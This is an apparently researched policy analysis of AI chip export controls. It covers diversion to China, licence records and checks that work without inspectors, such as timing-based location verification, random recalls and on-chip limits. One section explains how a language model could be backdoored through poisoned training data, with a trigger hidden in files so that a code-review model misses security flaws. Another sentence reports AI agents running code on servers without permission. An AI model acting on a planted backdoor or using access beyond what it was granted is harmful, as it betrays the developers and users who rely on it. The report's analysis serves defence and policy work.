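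Universities make it hard to tell civilian buyers from military ones. Most of the institutions that bought the 56 restricted chips in the C4ADS study have ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. Thubron also cites a Bloomberg review, which found that at least seven universities that support the armed forces and defence industry had sought access to the H200, some by renting it.

The evidence that diverted chips help Chinese police is much weaker. The buyers that WireScreen and CSET describe are military units and institutes connected to them, so the claim about police rests on what such chips could do, such as searching large amounts of video.

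### Alibaba's computing power abroad

Senator Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models in overseas data centres. These reports are a reason to worry about rented computing, but they don't show military use. More recent reporting gives stronger evidence of a link between Alibaba and the military, but doesn't establish one.

In *How Nvidia chips came within reach of Chinese military despite restrictions*, Mozur and Satariano cite three people who say Alibaba was Megaspeed's customer and financial backer. Alibaba also co-founded Zhejiang Lab in 2017, where some researchers work with the Chinese military. The lab's research includes automated cyberdefence, and one researcher wrote a paper with air force scientists about simulating an attack on a foreign aircraft carrier group.

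聯合新聞網's *輝達晶片恐供中國軍方使用 紐時揭供應鏈內幕*, a Chinese-language summary of the same investigation, adds that a Megaspeed subsidiary ran the chips for Alibaba in Johor, Malaysia. Undersea cables through Singapore let Alibaba and its customers use the chips from China.

It is unknown whether the lab ever used those chips. Alibaba calls the suggestion that it serves the military "groundless", and its cloud terms forbid military use. But like other providers, Alibaba can't normally see what its customers compute, so the ban is hard to enforce. The lab may not have needed Megaspeed anyway. According to Mozur and Satariano, a state-owned company that sells the lab computing power advertises access to restricted Nvidia chips.

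US policy left another route open for a year. After BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it left unclear whether sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad still needed a licence. Guidance issued on 31 May 2026 confirmed that they did, but let the companies keep using chips they already had. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), published by FDD, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, calls this a failure of enforcement but concedes that nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies obtained this way. This is good evidence of a lapse, but the cause was a change of policy, and the military benefit is again an inference.

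### Poisoned data and altered hardware

Laboratory experiments support the fear of poisoned data, though no one has shown the harm in a released frontier model. Souly and colleagues needed only a few hundred documents to make small models produce gibberish when triggered. To mount a serious attack, someone would have to get the documents past the developer's filters, plant a hidden behaviour that survives later training, and find a way to present the trigger to the finished model.

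The last step, triggering the backdoor, may be the easiest. If a company uses a model to review code, an attacker could put the trigger in a file and hope the model overlooks a security flaw. Other developers might also build products on a poisoned model and unknowingly pass the backdoor on, so a missed check at one supplier could affect many companies.

Altered hardware is a reasonable worry, but the evidence for it is the weakest of all these dangers because there is no known case in an AI data centre. A worn or fake chip would most likely crash or slow the training run, which hurts its owner but is easy to notice. A chip that occasionally gives a wrong number without crashing is worse, because the error can spread through the calculation before anyone sees it. Malicious firmware might also copy a model as the chip loads it.

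### What a thief could take during an outage

A thief can copy a finished model in much less time than it takes to train one. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fill a terabyte. Copying it over a connection that carries a billion bits a second would take a little over two hours. If a network failure kept the staff who watch for unusual traffic locked out for a day, the thief could finish before they regained access. If the data centre automatically limited the connection to 10 million bits a second, the same copy would take more than nine days.

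Stolen computing time is less useful for training. Someone who hijacked 1,000 H100s for a 60-hour weekend could do about 9 × 10^22 operations, or about 1/240 of the estimated total used to train GPT-4. That would be enough to adapt an existing model or run one on a large scale, but far too little to train a frontier model from scratch.

Criminals have long stolen computing time by hijacking cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency. OpenAI's agents also ran code on Hugging Face's servers without permission. But neither is evidence of a theft that succeeded because a war or an outage had stopped the monitoring. The risk that someone could steal a frontier model during a lapse is still supported only by argument.

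American developers' models are allegedly copied even in normal conditions. Pearson (2026), in *China Gets Restricted AI Chips Via Smuggling, House Panel Says*, reports that the House Select Committee on China accused the country of extracting capabilities from American developers "through industrial-scale fraud". A company can do this without the original model's file by distillation, which means sending huge numbers of questions through ordinary-looking accounts and training its own model on the answers. A developer whose customer checks and usage monitoring were down would be slower to notice, but the committee did not attribute the alleged copying to such a lapse.

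### If Washington sells the chips anyway

The US government has itself approved large sales of AI chips to China, which is one reason to doubt that lapses matter much. On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licence records for Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, both at least as fast as the H100 by the US measure. The records show that BIS approved about 879,000 of these chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million requested, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

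That is about a third more than Epoch AI's middle estimate of all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies, all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, account for 31 per cent of the total. It seems odd to pursue a smuggler over a few hundred chips while approving 75,000 for Alibaba.

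The comparison is weaker than it looks, because most of the approved chips may never have been shipped. In February 2026 a senior export enforcement official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) lists large orders for Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and the ride-hailing company DiDi that the records mark as "not shipped". Those orders alone total roughly 475,000 chips, more than half the total.

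The records end on 11 May, and some chips shipped later. The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* reports that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, confirmed the first shipments in July. He described them as "very few shipments" compared with the number of licences, according to FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026). Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. If Epoch AI's estimate is roughly right, smugglers have so far delivered far more computing power than shipments under these licences have.

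A licensed sale also leaves the government with more control than smuggling does, because BIS knows the buyer and can refuse the next order. A licensed exporter must also meet conditions that a smuggler doesn't. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026), the exporter must show that the sale won't reduce supply for US customers, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent US laboratory has tested the chips.

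But those conditions don't determine where the computing power ends up. Expert witnesses told Congress that keeping privately bought chips from helping China's military would be nearly impossible, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* (2026). FDD argues that even limited sales help the military by narrowing the gap in chip quality. If these arguments are right, both licensed sales and smuggling pose a risk.

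Licensing also depends on these checks. Dhar, in *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military*, reports that every application rated the risk of diversion as low. Yet one, for more than 40,000 H200s, named a company connected to Megaspeed. Reporters who visited the Chinese offices of two other firms named in applications found them empty. An empty office doesn't prove that a firm is a front, but a visit before shipment would have been an easy way to find out more. Without such visits, the wrong buyers can get chips under a licence, without smuggling.

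### Do the controls speed up Chinese chips?

As Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang argued that bans backfire because they force Chinese companies to innovate. Tom's Hardware agrees that the controls fuelled the rise of Chinese chip makers, which are slowly catching up. On this view, a strictly enforced ban gives the United States a few years' advantage, but the country loses the Chinese market and its influence over how China builds AI.

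Supporters of the controls reply that the substitutes are still poor. In November 2026 a congressional commission reported that China's military was still trying to get Nvidia chips because Chinese processors lagged behind (AsiaOne, *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs*, 2026). In the commission's view, the controls keep the military behind (Stan, *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips*, 2026). The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2025) adds that Huawei's flagship chip, often cited as proof of China's progress, was apparently made in Taiwan and South Korea.

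The same committee argues that a country's total computing power matters more than the efficiency of any one chip. A Chinese company can make up for slower chips by using more of them, but only if Chinese factories can produce enough. In a later report, the House Select Committee on China says that flaws in China's chipmaking equipment have led to weaker chips and dependence on foreign cloud computing. It also concedes that China lawfully buys large volumes of advanced chips, so smuggled chips are only part of China's supply.

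Both sides have an interest in the answer, since Nvidia wants to sell chips and the committees have spent years defending the controls. After a classified briefing in April 2026, two Republican chairmen said the controls had "strengthened America's advantage" (House Intelligence Committee, 2026), but outsiders can't examine what they heard.

Huang could be right that scarcity encourages Chinese investment even if, as the committees argue, it has held China back so far. But China's government was already promoting domestic chips and, according to Thubron, has pushed companies away from Nvidia's H20. Freer sales might therefore slow Chinese chip makers less than Huang suggests.

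If Huang is right that scarcity drives Chinese companies to build their own chips, a failed check that lets Nvidia chips through should slow that work a little. But the buyer would still get better chips now, and the government would not know who had them.

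## Which checks could keep working without inspectors on site?

If BIS can't send an officer to a data centre, it could still learn roughly where a chip is from how quickly the chip responds to a message. This method, called delay-based location verification, requires no visit or appointment with a foreign ministry. Avellar and Grunewald rate its effectiveness as high, the same as for in-person inspections. They also describe video inspections and random recalls of chips, which take more people. BIS does not yet use the timing check or random recalls, so the case for them is based on how they work rather than on results.

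### How a reply time limits the distance

The check adds a clock to attestation. A landmark server, which is a trusted server at a known place, carries it out in four steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the signature.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks that the signature belongs to that chip.
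4. The landmark works out the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Nobody can prepare the signature in advance, because the number is new each time. An ordinary computer placed beside the landmark can't sign for a chip in another country, because it doesn't have the chip's key.

The signal has to travel out and back, so:

Greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond (ms), so a 4 ms round trip puts the chip within about 400 km of the landmark. Light in a vacuum travels about 300 km per ms, which gives a looser limit of about 600 km. The 600 km limit is safer because radio and laser links through the air are nearly as fast as light in a vacuum, and no signal can travel faster than that.

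Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore. A signal from Singapore therefore needs at least about 26 ms to get there and back through fibre, or about 17 ms at the speed of light in a vacuum. For a landmark in Singapore, the two limits work out like this:

| Round trip | Limit in fibre | Limit in a vacuum | Could the chip be in Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ms | 400 km | 600 km | No |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Only over a link faster than fibre |
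| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | Yes |

Real replies take longer than the minimum because cables bend, network equipment adds delay and the chip needs time to sign. If signing took 20 ms, the timing would only show that a chip in the next room was within 2,000 km of the landmark. The operator could subtract the usual signing time, but then a chip that signed faster than usual would look closer than it was. Making signing fast would be safer.

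Malaysia and Singapore are far enough from China for a generous limit on reply time to work. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so a 4 ms reply to a landmark there wouldn't rule out southern China. The operator would need a faster reply or several landmarks. Each reply time places the chip within a circle around that landmark, and the chip has to lie inside all of the circles. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) describes a version that times signals to several servers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks of landmarks near places with a high risk of diversion.

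Passing a location check shows only where a chip is, not who is using it. The Nvidia chips that a Megaspeed subsidiary reportedly ran for Alibaba in Johor would have passed because they were in Malaysia.

### When a cable is cut

Damage to an undersea cable forces traffic onto a longer route. Suppose a chip in Johor usually answers a landmark in Singapore within 4 ms, but takes 60 ms after a cable is cut. The fibre limit then grows from 400 km to 6,000 km, a radius that covers nearly all of China. Through no fault of their own, the owner can no longer prove that the chip is in Malaysia.

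Damage to the network can delay a chip's reply, but it can't make the signal travel faster than light, so a chip in Shenzhen still needs at least 17 ms to answer a query from Singapore. When the network fails, the check therefore produces false alarms rather than passing chips that are too far away.

Thousands of false alarms at once are still a problem, because officials might ignore the results until the network recovers, and a smuggler could move chips in the meantime. The moved chips would keep failing the check after the repair, so the outage would only delay their discovery, as long as somebody ran the check again. A landmark in the same city as the data centre would also help, because its messages wouldn't have to cross the sea.

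### Costs and weak points

The timing check is cheap. Using estimates from earlier work by Brass and Aarne, Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. For comparison, $12.5 million would buy about 500 H100s at $25,000 each. A rudimentary version of the check has already worked on H100s.

The biggest gap is during transit and storage, because a chip can't respond without power and a network connection. In the Super Micro case, there would have been no replies to time while the servers were in boxes. But a genuine buyer has little reason to leave chips unplugged for long, so BIS could require a first reply within, say, 90 days of delivery. The servers that allegedly left for China in April and May 2025 would have missed that deadline by about August, four months before Commerce inspected the replicas.

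Someone who obtained a chip's secret key could put the key in a computer near a landmark and run the chip elsewhere. In 2025, academic researchers with physical access to servers extracted secret keys, in some cases including attestation keys, from Intel and AMD processors. Both companies said their products were not designed to resist such physical attacks. These were general-purpose processors rather than AI accelerators, so the research did not defeat a timing check. The research is still a good reason not to rely on a hardware key alone, since anyone who holds a smuggled chip has physical access to it.

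The landmarks are another weak point. An intruder who controls one can make it report whatever times the intruder likes.

Avellar and Grunewald also warn that people can slow a reply by sending it on a detour, or speed it up with dark fibre (spare optical cable that a company leases for its own use). How much this matters depends on how the operator interprets the times. Suppose ordinary internet traffic from Shenzhen to Singapore takes 40 ms, and the operator treats anything under 35 ms as proof that a chip is not in Shenzhen. A chip in Shenzhen could pass that test by using a private line that took 30 ms. No private line could cut the time to 4 ms, so dark fibre can't fool an operator who relies on the physical limit. Detours don't help a chip pass that stricter test either, though they can hide which country it is in.

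### Inspections by video

A video link can replace some of what an inspector sees. Avellar and Grunewald call one version remote video inspection, in which fixed cameras monitor the server halls. Precedents outside AI include the nuclear agency's sealed cameras and the remote-controlled cameras that UN weapons inspectors installed at missile-engine test stands in Iraq to confirm that nobody was running prohibited tests.

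Somebody has to install the cameras, so a government that waits until the borders close will be too late. The other danger is fake footage, since software can now generate a convincing video of a tidy server room. Avellar and Grunewald suggest several defences:

- The auditor controls the encrypted video stream.
- Each camera carries its own secret key, which proves that the footage comes from that device.
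- Every camera stands in view of another, so that anyone who covers one appears on the other.
- Laser scanners detect movement around the servers, so a cheat would have to deceive two kinds of sensor at once.

Cameras built to the nuclear agency's standard are not sold commercially, so data centres would have to use ordinary security cameras that have only some of these features.

In a directed walkthrough, an employee carries a camera through the building and follows an auditor's instructions, such as to hold up a code, go to a particular rack or open a server. This needs no permanent cameras, so it could start within days of a travel ban, but the data centre must cooperate and the auditor must be at work.

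Replica servers could look real on camera, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest confirming serial numbers with attestation. The auditor could go further and have the employee unplug the server being checked, to see whether the signed replies stop. If they continue, the chip sending them is somewhere else.

Avellar and Grunewald rate both kinds of video check as medium in effectiveness, lower than an on-site visit. That seems right, because an inspector on site can leave the planned route and notice things outside the camera's view.

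### Recalling chips at random

BIS could also ask owners to send chips to its own officials. In the scheme Avellar and Grunewald describe, BIS or an auditor picks serial numbers at random, and the owners have 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. They would use an established courier such as DHL, whose records make it harder to ship a chip secretly from another country. Staff there check each chip and send it back.

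Recalling a small random sample of chips can reveal that many are missing. If 10 per cent of the chips are gone and 29 are recalled at random, the chance that at least one of those 29 is missing is 1 − 0.9^29, or about 95 per cent.

| Share of chips gone | Chips to recall for about a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 37% | 7 |

The last row uses the gap of 50,000 chips that Bloomberg reported at Megaspeed. If all of them had left, recalling seven of the 136,000 chips would very probably have shown that some were missing. The numbers in the table barely depend on fleet size, so an owner of 100,000 chips would not have to send more than an owner of 5,000.

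However, one missing chip isn't proof of smuggling. If BIS recalled 29 chips from a list that was a year out of date, there would be about a 12 per cent chance that an honest owner had already scrapped at least one of them, at the replacement rate of 0.45 per cent a year mentioned earlier. Two or three missing chips would be much harder to explain.

A smuggler might also be able to retrieve one chip before the deadline, since a flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours. Doing so repeatedly would be harder, because the chips would by then belong to buyers who had paid well for them and would have to take them out of working servers.

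Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption for owners, since data centres already swap out faulty chips, and BIS could lend replacements. They may be too optimistic about the newest racks, in which several chips share a liquid-cooled board. The embassies would also need secure storage and staff who can spot a replica. To keep the cost down, the scheme could start in a few countries, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

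The recalls could continue even if borders closed, because a chip in Malaysia only has to reach an office in Malaysia. They would stop if a war halted courier services or forced embassy staff to leave.

### A register of chips

Random recalls need a list of chips to draw from, and timing checks need a record of where each chip is supposed to be. Avellar and Grunewald therefore propose that BIS keep a central registry of each chip's serial number, owner and registered location.

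No such registry exists yet, though it would need only ordinary technology. Avellar and Grunewald list it among the steps that would take about a year. Keeping it accurate would be difficult. American exporters can report their sales, but a chip may then pass through two resellers in different countries, and BIS would need those firms or their governments to report each transfer.

In a crisis, the registry would still hold the last known location of every chip if BIS kept a copy somewhere safe. After a strike on a data centre, officials could use it to ask which chips the owner had moved, scrapped or lost. The registry would go out of date within weeks if the staff who update it were at home or owners were too busy to report.

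### Limits built into the chip

A chip could also restrict its own use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI, several of which would count a chip's operations or stop it after a set number. In one design, the chip has an allowance that falls as it computes, and the owner needs a new signed licence to refill it. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed would use up an allowance of 10^21 operations in about 29 days.

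Engineers have proposed three ways to build the counter:

| Design | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Many small security blocks | Up to 10,000 blocks across the chip each check the licence | The blocks are exposed across the chip's surface |
| A separate guarantee processor | A second processor in a sealed case watches everything that enters or leaves the chip | A single point of failure, and it may slow the chip |
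| Existing performance counters | The chip already counts operations for debugging | Firmware can get at the counters, so a cheat may too |

Each small block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use about half a per cent of the H100's 80 billion.

These limits are much further from use than the other methods. Ansari rates on-chip metering as needing research and development, his second-lowest category, because nobody has a working prototype. He cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that the chips would take another four years to become widespread. If work began now, they would be widespread in 2032 at the earliest. Owners of today's chips could keep using them without any limit.

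Ansari also argues that designers should aim for hardware that shows signs of tampering, since no chip can resist every attack by a determined state. But someone has to look at the chip to see those signs, so this check still needs inspectors.

On-chip limits could shut down data centres that follow the rules during a crisis. If the licence office closed for six weeks, as much of the US government did in 2025, data centres with a 29-day allowance would have to stop in the fifth week. A longer allowance would avoid this, but would also let smugglers use chips for longer before they stopped working.

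### Which methods survive which losses?

The ratings below are our own, based on how each method works. "Staff" means the US officials who run the check or act on its results, and "host" means the data centre or its government.

| Method | Inspectors can't travel | Network fails | Staff are absent | Host won't cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing check | Works | Honest chips fail too | Runs automatically, but nobody follows up | Host can disconnect chips; silence is a warning |
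| Fixed cameras | Work if already installed | Live view stops; stored footage may help | Record, but nobody watches | Host can cut them off, visibly |
| Directed walkthrough | Works | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Random recall | Works while couriers run | Works slowly, by phone | Stops | Stops; refusal is a warning |
| Registry | Works | Updates arrive late | Goes out of date | Relies on outside records |
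| On-chip limits (not yet built) | Work | Work until the licence runs out | Work until the licence runs out | Work unless the host tampers with them |
| Heat images from above | Work | Work | Nobody analyses them | Work |

The table includes heat images because they need nothing from the host. Ansari notes that infrared imaging can reveal undeclared data centres, which the other methods would miss because they only cover declared chips. But a hot building might hold a climate simulation or ordinary office servers, and Ansari found no study of how often power readings alone would raise a false alarm. Training BLOOM, an older language model, used an average of only about 150 kilowatts. That would probably not stand out from ordinary industry, so the method is best kept for very large sites.

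A timing check could cover every connected chip, leaving walkthroughs and recalls for the few that stop responding. This would save scarce staff for the cases that need a person. Every method in the table still depends on somebody following up, and the auditors' finding that BIS lost track of visits for years suggests that follow-up may be the hardest part to sustain.

### Nvidia's location software

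Nvidia introduced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. Jacobs's *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* explains that customers install and run the software themselves. It reports each chip's location, temperature, power use and workload to a dashboard on Nvidia's cloud platform. According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách*, every data-centre chip gets a digital certificate in the factory and uses it to sign these readings, along with the network delay.

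A customer can't shorten the delay if Nvidia's server times the reply. But if the customer's own software measures the delay and passes it on, a dishonest customer could try to change the number before the chip signs it.

The software was optional at first, and Jacobs thought it unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline to use it. By early November 2026, however, cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). Partners get preferred access to scarce chips, which gives companies a strong incentive to enrol. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require the software for all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States, so that they can prove the identity and location of their chips in BIS audits.

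Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. That is fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The owners of those chips are unlikely to enrol them.

The requirement also applies only to neoclouds. A company that buys servers for its own use, as Company-1 claimed to in the Super Micro case, may still be free to refuse. Even so, the software could make it easier to test a seller's claims. Tom's Hardware reports that Jensen Huang said Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips. Yet Bloomberg found that Nvidia's catalogue listed about 50,000 fewer chips than Megaspeed had imported. BIS could check such a statement against signed replies from each chip instead of relying on Nvidia's word.

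### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of check on advanced chips that go abroad. In early December 2026 it was close to passing but not yet law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, so the Act's chances look good. However, she relies on anonymous sources, and negotiators had not yet released the final text.

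The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved an earlier version of the Chip Security Act in March. That version would also require chip makers to report credible information about diversion and the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

Under the March text of the Chip Security Act, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Commerce would have up to a year after the Act became law to require a mechanism that allows reliable checks for diversion, "to the maximum extent practicable". If the Act became law in December 2026, the requirement might not arrive until December 2027. It would cover chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so chips that are already abroad and stay with their owners would apparently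 not be covered.

Commerce would also choose the mechanism, which could be a timing check or "periodic on-site audits or inventories". If it chose only audits, the Act would add work for inspectors, and its checks would fail in the same crises as today's visits. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that periodic visits let a smuggler prepare and argues for random or short-notice ones. The staged warehouses in the Super Micro case support that view.

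There are better reasons to choose the timing check. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes it as the hardest of the options to evade, and the research centre CSET found it the cheapest.

In March the chip makers' trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

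Nvidia's decision two weeks later to require location software is better evidence than a remembered conversation, because it is hard to argue that Nvidia can't provide software it tells its customers to use. But covering 100,000 chips that belong mostly to willing customers is easier than catching an owner who is trying to cheat.

### Would tracking weaken the chips' security?

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in its H20 chip. The regulator cited American proposals to track chips and claims that Nvidia's chips could be located or shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors, or hidden ways for an outsider to get in, and the regulator published no technical proof of one. Nvidia has also argued against building in a "kill switch", because a hacker who found it could use it too.

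Reporting a chip's location is very different from controlling the chip. Fleet Intelligence cannot switch a chip off, according to Jacobs, and customers can inspect its code. Infobae notes that the Chip Security Act would let officials locate chips but not disable them. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a chip to verify its licence before it could connect. Nvidia's warning about kill switches applies much more to that plan than to the current Act.

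A narrow timing check would reveal little, since the chip only signs a random number. Fleet Intelligence collects more, including how hard each chip is working. A foreign customer could reasonably worry about who sees this data, even if the software has no flaws. Any new firmware may also contain mistakes, and a mistake that reaches every chip at once is worse than one in a single data centre. An up-to-date list of where the world's AI chips are would also help an enemy plan strikes like those on Amazon's buildings in the Gulf. The registry and the landmark records would therefore need good protection.

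China also has other reasons to object to location checks. They would hinder Chinese buyers of smuggled chips, and suspicion of Nvidia helps the Chinese government, which wants companies to buy Chinese processors. The security concern could still be valid. American officials would presumably also want to examine a Chinese chip that reported its position to Beijing.

Beijing could also forbid data centres in China from responding to an American company's servers. BIS would then have no automatic way to check on the H20s and H200s that Nvidia has lawfully sold there, and would again depend on the ministry that schedules its visits.

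## What rules would keep checks from being waived in an emergency?

If China forbade its data centres to respond to Nvidia's servers, BIS would have to decide whether to keep approving chips for them. Every rule that requires a check will eventually apply to a case where nobody can make the check, and the shipment, customer or AI system must then either go ahead unchecked or wait. If the rule doesn't specify which, whoever is on duty will decide.

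Under US export law, goods that need a licence can't ship until BIS issues one, but goods due for a post-shipment verification have already left. BIS also sets a starting point for its licence decisions, such as a presumption of denial. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) reports that on 15 January 2026, BIS replaced that presumption for certain chips with case-by-case review under strict conditions. An application with an unfinished check should normally fail under a presumption of denial, whereas case-by-case review requires an official to judge how much the unfinished check matters. This is more flexible but leaves more room for pressure from superiors.

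### What each mistake costs

Suppose there is a probability p that a transaction is a diversion, which would do harm H. If the transaction is honest, delaying it costs D. Waiting is then the better choice when:

p × H > (1 − p) × D

If a buyer orders 1,000 H100s that would each rent for $2 an hour, a month's delay costs the buyer about $1.4 million in lost rent. If officials put the harm from diverting the order at $50 million, they should wait whenever they think the chance of diversion is above about 3 per cent. Nobody can put a reliable figure on the harm, so this calculation won't settle an argument between Nvidia and the House Select Committee on China. But it helps explain why officials should treat a hospital that has lost its computers differently. Patients could die during the delay, and a hospital needs too few chips to do much harm with them.

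The probability that a blocked check involves a dishonest buyer also depends on the rule. If shipments go ahead whenever a check is impossible, dishonest buyers have a good reason to make it impossible, so they are probably more common among blocked checks than among all buyers. A rule that always makes people wait would instead let anyone who can knock out the licensing computers stop lawful trade.

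It also matters whether officials can undo the decision later. A cloud provider can cut off a tenant in minutes, but BIS can rarely get a shipped chip back. It is therefore safer to go ahead with cloud customers than with shipments, though a tenant may download a finished model before being cut off. The provider could reduce that risk by capping the tenant's computing capacity. A new customer limited to 750 H100s for 30 days, running at 40 per cent of peak speed, could do about 8 × 10^23 operations, less than 1 per cent of California's threshold for a frontier model.

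### Article 46 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has an emergency exemption. Before a company sells or uses a high-risk AI system, such as one that identifies people by their faces, the system normally has to go through a conformity assessment to establish that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 46 lets a national authority allow the system before the assessment is complete. The European Commission's *Recital 130* explains that getting new technology quickly may be crucial for people's health and safety.

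*Article 46 Derogation from Conformity Assessment Procedure*, reproduced in full by Mishcon de Reya, lets an authority approve a system for use before its conformity assessment is finished, but only for "exceptional reasons" of public security, the protection of life and health, environmental protection or the protection of key industrial and infrastructural assets. The authority must also conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, which the exemption does not waive. It is a little odd, though, to expect an authority to reach that conclusion before the assessment meant to support it has ended.

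The permission lasts for a "limited period" while the assessment continues, but Article 46 sets no maximum. The authority must tell the Commission and the other member states, which have 15 calendar days to object. If nobody objects, the law treats the permission as justified. Otherwise, the Commission consults the country and the companies concerned and can have the permission withdrawn.

In an urgent case, police and civil protection authorities may start using a system and ask for permission during or after its use. If the authority refuses permission, they must stop at once and discard all the results. This rule is strict, but it can't undo actions already taken on the results, such as an arrest based on a face match. The authority also doesn't have to share sensitive police data with other countries, which could make it hard for those countries to object properly within 15 days.

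These rules are untested because the high-risk duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 46 leaves those products to the emergency rules in the laws that govern them, so in practice it will start to matter in December 2027. Even then, the high-risk duties won't cover most systems already on the market unless somebody significantly changes their design.

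Article 46 of the EU AI Act doesn't cover chips, cloud capacity or the training content summaries that providers of general-purpose models must publish, so it is more useful as a template for other laws. It lists the grounds for an exemption, gives outsiders a chance to object and sets out what happens after a refusal, but it doesn't set a fixed end date for the exemption.

### Emergency powers over chips and cloud capacity

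Neither the EU nor the United States seems to have an equivalent of Article 46 for chips or cloud capacity. Their best-known emergency powers deal with who gets scarce goods first. The EU's Chips Act of 2023 allows priority orders in a declared semiconductor crisis. US presidents have used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies fill government orders first, as with ventilators in 2020.

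A buyer moved to the front of the queue still has to be checked. A ministry or hospital with priority is also easy to identify. The buyers it displaces probably face the greater danger, because they may turn to brokers they hardly know, as manufacturers did in 2021.

In the United States, officials have usually weakened checks on chips through ordinary discretion rather than emergency powers. BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule and suspended the Affiliates Rule without having to declare an emergency or give an outside body 15 days to object. An American version of Article 46 could make waivers harder to get, but only if it replaced that discretion. If Congress added it to the existing powers, officials would have another way to waive checks.

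### Respirators in 2020

US regulators made both mistakes with face masks within a few months. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Reissues EUA for Non-NIOSH Approved Respirators Manufactured in China* recounts that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at first barred various kinds of protective equipment from abroad, particularly from China. When hospitals ran short, it admitted Chinese respirators without the usual approval from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH).

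| Date in 2020 | What the FDA did |
|---|---|
| 3 April | Admitted Chinese respirators under an emergency authorisation |
| 7 May | Withdrew authorisation from over 50 manufacturers |
| 6 June | Tightened the conditions again and excluded decontaminated respirators |
| 15 October | Stopped adding models to the list |

One way for a manufacturer or importer to get onto the April list was to submit a report from a recognised independent laboratory. MLO's *FDA removes disposable respirators from EUA list* (2020) reports that some of the respirators then filtered out less than 95 per cent of particles in independent tests. According to AIHA's *FDA Reissues Emergency Use Authorization for Respirators from China*, an FDA official said that NIOSH had done the testing. Faegre Drinker's *FDA Revises EUA Criteria for Respirators Manufactured in China* (2020) notes that the list of authorised manufacturers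 shrank from a peak of about 80 to 14.

According to an FDA statement quoted in GBCA's *Not All Filtering Facepiece Respirators Provide Adequate Respiratory Protection*, the agency removed every respirator it had admitted based on laboratory reports, whether or not it had passed the NIOSH tests. This removed some good masks during a shortage, so the numbers above don't show that four fifths of the manufacturers made bad ones.

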